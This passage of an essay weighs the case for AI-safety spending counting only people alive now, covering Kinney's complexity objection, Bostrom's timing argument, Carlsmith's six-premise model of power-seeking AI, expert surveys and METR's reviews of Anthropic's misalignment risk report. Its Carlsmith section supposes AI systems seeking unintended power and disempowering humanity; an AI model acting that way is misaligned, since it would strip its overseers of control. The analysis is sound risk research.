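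Greaves and MacAskill assume that a billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which amounts to 80,000 present lives. If only those lives count, AI safety falls behind the charity by a factor of 2.5, whereas it beat bednets by a factor of 4,000 when $10^{14}$ future people were included. A slightly more hopeful guess about what the money achieves would put AI safety ahead even without future people.

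A forum post from 2022, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, offers such a guess. It starts from an old estimate that 100 million dollars a year would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If the spending lasts 30 years and the risk is 10%, saving the life of someone alive today costs 375 dollars, compared with 4,500 dollars for charities that distribute bednets. The post still concludes that giving priority to existential risk may depend on caring about future people, because these numbers are rough and work on animal welfare might do about as well. A commenter added that the cheapest opportunities have already gone, and guessed that the returns on money given now are 10 to 100 times lower than those on the first billion. A tenfold drop would leave AI safety barely ahead of bednets, and a hundredfold drop would put it well behind.

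The table shows the effect of spending a billion dollars under each assumption. The row for Shulman and Thornley covers their whole programme and is based on five billion deaths per catastrophe, while the other rows are based on eight billion.

| | Reduction in risk | Present lives saved, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, for the first money spent | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |
| *Needed to break even for Americans* | 1 in 4.4 million | 1,800 |
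| Shulman and Thornley | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 80,000 | 12,500 to 62,500 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| *Needed to match a \$5,000-per-life charity* | 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 |
| The 2022 post, for AI | 1 in 3,000 | 2.7 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and none is based on a measured effect of safety spending on risk. Most justify some public spending, but only the most optimistic justifies giving AI priority over the best charities for people alive now.

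Leaving out future people also changes how catastrophes rank. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a disaster that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains that the second is only slightly worse if we count only the present generation, but far worse if we count every generation that would have followed. Nuclear war therefore ranks higher when future people are left out. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation become a lower priority, because they would save hardly anyone now living.

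### Kinney's preference for people in danger now

The near-term case needs no estimate of how many people will ever live, but Cooper's theorem applies to a belief network about the next decade as much as to one about the next million years. With fewer lives at stake, the risk must be larger to justify the spending, and a larger risk takes less computation to find by sampling. Spending a billion dollars on AI cannot match the charity if the total risk is below 1 in 40,000, and at the sampling rate Kinney uses, a computer would need less than two hours to find a catastrophe that likely in a model. But Kinney doubts that anyone has a credible model of AI catastrophe to sample from.

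In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, Kinney recommends that effective altruists go back to helping people who are already in danger. His example is Peter Singer's 1972 thought experiment, in which a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child but would ruin some clothes. The passer-by doesn't have to forecast anything, because the child is visibly drowning and a rescue would clearly work. Kinney thinks aid to the global poor is similar. He would also have effective altruists keep working on climate change and nuclear war, which threaten living people and for which he thinks there are good models.

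Several commenters objected that the argument proves too much. One pointed out that nobody can compute all the consequences of saving the child, just as nobody can for funding AI safety. If we should choose the act with the best total consequences, it may be NP-hard to determine whether saving the child is better than walking on. The same commenter noted that people who follow moral rules forbidding any act with a nonzero chance of killing someone would face the problem too.

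Kinney answered that we should be sceptical when someone assigns a positive probability to an event that has never happened and for which there is no well-developed model. He thinks long-term predictions concern such events more often than short-term ones do. Before anyone incurs massive costs to prevent such an event, he wants a model from which people can demonstrably compute its probability.

This reply defends spending on bednets by appealing to precedent, since malaria kills children every year. But an extinction caused by AI would be unprecedented whether it happened in 2035 or 3035, so Kinney's standard counts against both the near-term and the far-future case for spending to reduce AI risk.

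The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because the commenter asked about all the consequences of saving the child, and many of those are unprecedented as well. Kinney could say that we should compare only the effects for which we have good evidence. But longtermists do something similar when they reason with small networks, so his case would depend on the quality of their evidence. He could instead say that people have a duty to rescue others whatever the total consequences, and the commenter allowed for this by directing the objection at those who help in order to promote the good. But a duty of rescue doesn't settle which charity to support, and Kinney wants effective altruists to help efficiently.

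Philosophers have a similar dispute about cluelessness, the worry that the remote effects of our actions outweigh the effects we can foresee, so we have no idea which actions are best. Saving a child from malaria changes who will be born in later generations, and nobody can tell whether those changes are good or bad overall. The commenter cited a suggestion by Greaves that we are more clueless about near-term aid than about long-term interventions. One reason to think so is that people who try to prevent extinction are aiming at the large, remote effect, whereas people who donate bednets choose them for a small, immediate effect and ignore the remote ones.

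Cluelessness comes from missing evidence, so unlike Kinney's problem, it would remain even with unlimited computation. If all consequences count, both problems affect bednets as well as AI safety. Counting only people alive now removes most of the remote effects, and so most of the worry about cluelessness, but it does not supply the model that Kinney asks for.

For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley have an argument that nearly meets Kinney's standard. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, and a pandemic that bad has occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth 32 billion dollars a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. The argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. They have no similar argument for AI, and they call their AI estimates the most speculative of the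 three.

### What people alive today could gain from AI

Anyone who counts only living people must also count how AI could benefit them. In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that if campaigners stress AI risk without longtermism, they may attract people who learn how much AI might do for their own generation, think the risk is small by comparison, and decide to speed up AI development.

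Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this reasoning. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence at once kills everyone with probability $x$, it still raises life expectancy as long as

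$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to one third.

Bostrom first compares launching advanced AI now with never launching it, then allows for delays during which safety research lowers the risk. For most starting risks and rates of progress, the best delay for existing people is no more than a few years. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant parts of their own lives. If the risk is very high and research cannot reduce it, that is a reason never to launch. In many cases he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

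His argument counts against long delays much more than against safety spending. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more living people than it kills only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For someone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, a reduction of 0.001 points would be more than enough to justify the delay. Safety work that causes no delay becomes *more* valuable on Bostrom's figures. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years of life expectancy for someone who would live to 1,400 if humanity survived, but less than five months for someone with 40 years left.

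Jones (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in slides on whether to develop AI at all. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for much faster growth. More risk-averse people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to their satisfaction once they are rich. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%.

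The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that a final judgement would have to weigh important factors he leaves out, and he sets aside the interests of future generations entirely. Kinney's standard is no easier to meet for claims about the benefits than for claims about the risks, since nobody has lived for 1,400 years and no tested model describes the medicine that would make it possible.

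## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe can be justified without a tested model

Kinney arrived at his standard by comparing AI with climate change and nuclear war. Climate scientists have many models that fit the data. None can make detailed predictions a century ahead, but all assign a positive probability to extremely harmful warming. Governments could launch their nuclear weapons today, and well-supported models describe what several explosions would do. For AI catastrophe, Kinney found only expert opinion and a thought experiment that I. J. Good published in 1966. Many longtermists took up Good's thought experiment after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

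As an example of expert opinion, Kinney quotes Ord on a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so as soon as 2025. These estimates are about AI's capabilities, so deriving a probability of catastrophe from them requires further premises. Kinney also said that nobody knew whether a superintelligence that could threaten humanity was physically possible. A commenter suggested that one could in principle copy a brilliant person's brain and run it faster. Kinney replied that this might be like speeding up an object that already moves at the speed of light, which is easy to imagine but physically impossible.

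Kinney therefore recommends "Models, not Forecasts" in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*. He argues that effective altruists who suspect that some system could cause a catastrophe should build a model of it, compare the model with data, refine it, and only then compute probabilities. He also thinks they should spend less on forecasting, including on sites such as Metaculus that combine many people's predictions.

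Nuclear war is an awkward example for Kinney. The models he has in mind describe what happens after a launch, but the probability of a launch depends on decisions that they do not cover. Ord's 5% for a full-scale nuclear war this century and his 10% for AI catastrophe are both judgements. Kinney seems willing to accept a judgement about what might trigger a disaster as long as the means of destruction are well understood, but with AI, people disagree about the means as well as the trigger.

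### Carlsmith's six premises

If forecasters use only networks they can compute, those networks still have to predict well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) offers such a network. He divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability | Carlsmith's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
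| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | Developers select for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control a system's objectives, but testing may expose many problems |
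| Some systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Less cautious developers will take the risk, though early failures may prompt a response |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, but things would already look dire |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | It would very probably destroy most of the future's value |

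The estimate is the product:

$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He describes his numbers as unstable and subjective, and he warns that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He also notes that the product of the six premises' probabilities is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises are false.

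Any dispute must be about the inputs, since the multiplication is simple, and the result depends heavily on them. Raising the third, fourth and fifth probabilities by 20 percentage points each gives 15%, and lowering them by 20 points each gives 0.9%. A reader who thinks that progress since 2021 has shown the first two premises to be true gets about 10% by multiplying the other four probabilities. Evidence about AI's abilities can therefore change the estimate, but it doesn't settle how often capable systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

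Kinney agreed that anyone can design a sparse network in which one node represents an AI apocalypse and inference is easy, but he did not see how such a network could justify the credences people derive from it, or a costly bet based on them. He thinks intelligence is too complex for anyone to make meaningful predictions about it without elaborate modelling. Carlsmith's model is explicit and tractable, so it meets half of Kinney's standard, but nobody has tested it against data.

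Another commenter replied that people often trust explicit models too much, including economic models that omit too many factors and climate models that may miss unlikely extremes. Forecasters can also do well with rough methods. To predict whether the president of Belarus will stay in office, for example, they can start with how long similar rulers have lasted and adjust for current circumstances. But forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar cases to start from.

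### Three meanings of probability

A commenter asked Kinney what kind of probability he had in mind and listed three: objective chance, credence (a personal degree of belief), and the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose that someone has tossed a coin and covered it with a hand. The objective chance of heads is now zero or one, because the coin has landed. For someone who hasn't looked, the evidence supports a probability of one half, and their credence might be one half too. But a gambler who feels lucky might have a credence of 0.9 on the same evidence.

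Cooper's theorem bears most directly on evidential probabilities, because working out what a large body of evidence supports can require inference in a large network. People can easily find their credences by introspection, but it may be intractable to check whether those credences are consistent with everything else they believe. The theorem doesn't undermine objective chances, which are the same whether or not anyone can calculate them, but people can't use chances they don't know as a guide.

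Carlsmith and survey respondents report credences, which can be consistent but inaccurate. For example, someone who is certain that machines can never plan may have perfectly consistent beliefs and still be wrong about AI.

A different commenter asked about logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of rational belief for reasoners with limited computing power. Someone who has no time to compute the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi can sensibly give each possible value a 10% chance, even though the digit is fixed and standard probability theory would require certainty about it. Logical induction requires only that no polynomial-time betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from the reasoner while risking a limited stake.

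Kinney admires logical induction but thinks it is too permissive to guide action. If nobody can determine in polynomial time whether a catastrophe's probability is zero, he argues, a reasoner may choose zero or any positive number, because nobody can exploit the mistake quickly. The commenter answered that a person who chose zero would bet against the catastrophe at any odds and would lose heavily after changing their mind. The theory supports the commenter in the long run, because a logical inductor eventually gives a positive probability to every statement that its axioms do not refute. But it allows any number at a given moment, and people deciding how to spend money need a number now. Logical induction also deals only with uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already accepts, while much of the doubt about AI concerns facts that nobody has yet observed.

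### Surveys and forecasting records

Experts have given many more estimates since Kinney wrote, and the estimates still vary widely. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version.

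In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. He put their question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models were trained on human writing. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

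*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects stronger predictions from individual researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

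The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a regular panel of experts about a more precise event: AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For the May–June 2026 round, its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%.

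The pace of progress therefore makes a fivefold difference, and forecasters have tended to underestimate it. In 2022 the institute held a tournament on existential risk for 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction). *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But neither group expected the AI progress that followed. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

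*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in most of its forecasts, the institute's regular panel also expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who warn of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics.

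The forecasters' errors in the tournament are a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but they are little evidence of how dangerous rapid progress would be. The tournament's experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and its superforecasters at 0.38%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the disagreement either, because it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only $0.9962/0.97$, or about 1.03.

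Estimates for smaller disasters are also hard to reconcile. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or losses of 100 billion dollars. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that by 2031 AI would cause a single event that killed 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. The overlap between risks in the first study, and its inclusion of gradual harms such as unemployment, may explain much of the difference. Even so, decision-makers could reach very different conclusions depending on which study they used.

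### Risk models built from data

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, comes closer to what Kinney wanted. It presents nine models of cyberattacks as Bayesian networks. Each covers the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and a million dollars of damage per success. The expected damage is 20 million dollars a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to 30 million.

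The estimates for a world without AI came from data on past threats, historical cases and expert review. The researchers then asked what an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking ability would imply for each number in the network. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the risk models, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A computer sampled the networks many times to produce a range for the annual damage. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage.

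These networks are explicit and practical to sample, so computational complexity was no obstacle. The weak point is the data. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. In the companion methods paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models easily. They explain that a model could still fail if it predicted a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly loss figures showed no effect, and its builders would then have to revise it.

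Yearly loss figures exist for cybercrime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, although it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused. If these models' predictions were compared with recorded losses over several years, the models could meet Kinney's standard for cyberattacks. The SaferAI researchers intend their method to cover loss of control over AI as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and a model of human disempowerment could not be tested against a yearly record of losses.

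*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for unprecedented events because they do not require a history of catastrophes. This helps in organising expert judgement, but the inputs are structured expert assessments of plausible ranges, so Kinney's objection to untested networks still applies. For existential catastrophe, researchers have a structure for an estimate but not the probabilities to put in it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) found no standard method for calculating the probability of such a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster from the probability that humanity never recovers from it, and stresses that an estimate would need an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence.

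### Evidence from existing AI systems

Developers can also examine the systems they have already built. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a structured argument that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claims that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

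METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

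A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for it. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

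Unlike the surveys, this evidence comes from the systems themselves. But it is not a data-supported model, because the reviewers reached their judgement without a tested method for computing a probability. Their judgement also depends mostly on what the models could not yet do, so it offers little reassurance about more capable models.

### Low or only uncertain

By Kinney's standard, nobody has yet justified a probability of extinction from AI, but this does not mean that the probability is low. An estimate of one in a million is a claim about the world, just like an estimate of 10%, and it also lacks a tested model. Kinney denies that ignorance justifies assigning a positive probability, and by the same reasoning it does not justify assigning zero.

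Someone who relies on expected value cannot treat uncertainty between high and low estimates as if it were a low estimate. Suppose a person gives equal weight to three models with risk estimates of 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The average is about 3.7%, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic model. To bring the average below 1 in 40,000, the level at which AI spending could not match a good charity for people alive now, the person would have to give the 10% model a weight of less than 1 in 4,000, which would require strong evidence against that model.

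Kinney could reply that this procedure rewards anyone who invents a frightening model. That is a fair warning, so a model needs some support before it gets substantial weight. Carlsmith's premises have some, since he gives reasons for each and evidence has begun to bear on the first two, but nobody can calculate how much weight they deserve. Carlsmith also cautions that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong. A sceptic can lower the estimate on these grounds, but how far to lower it would be another untested judgement. METR's reviews are better evidence for a low number, though only for the models Anthropic had in July 2026.
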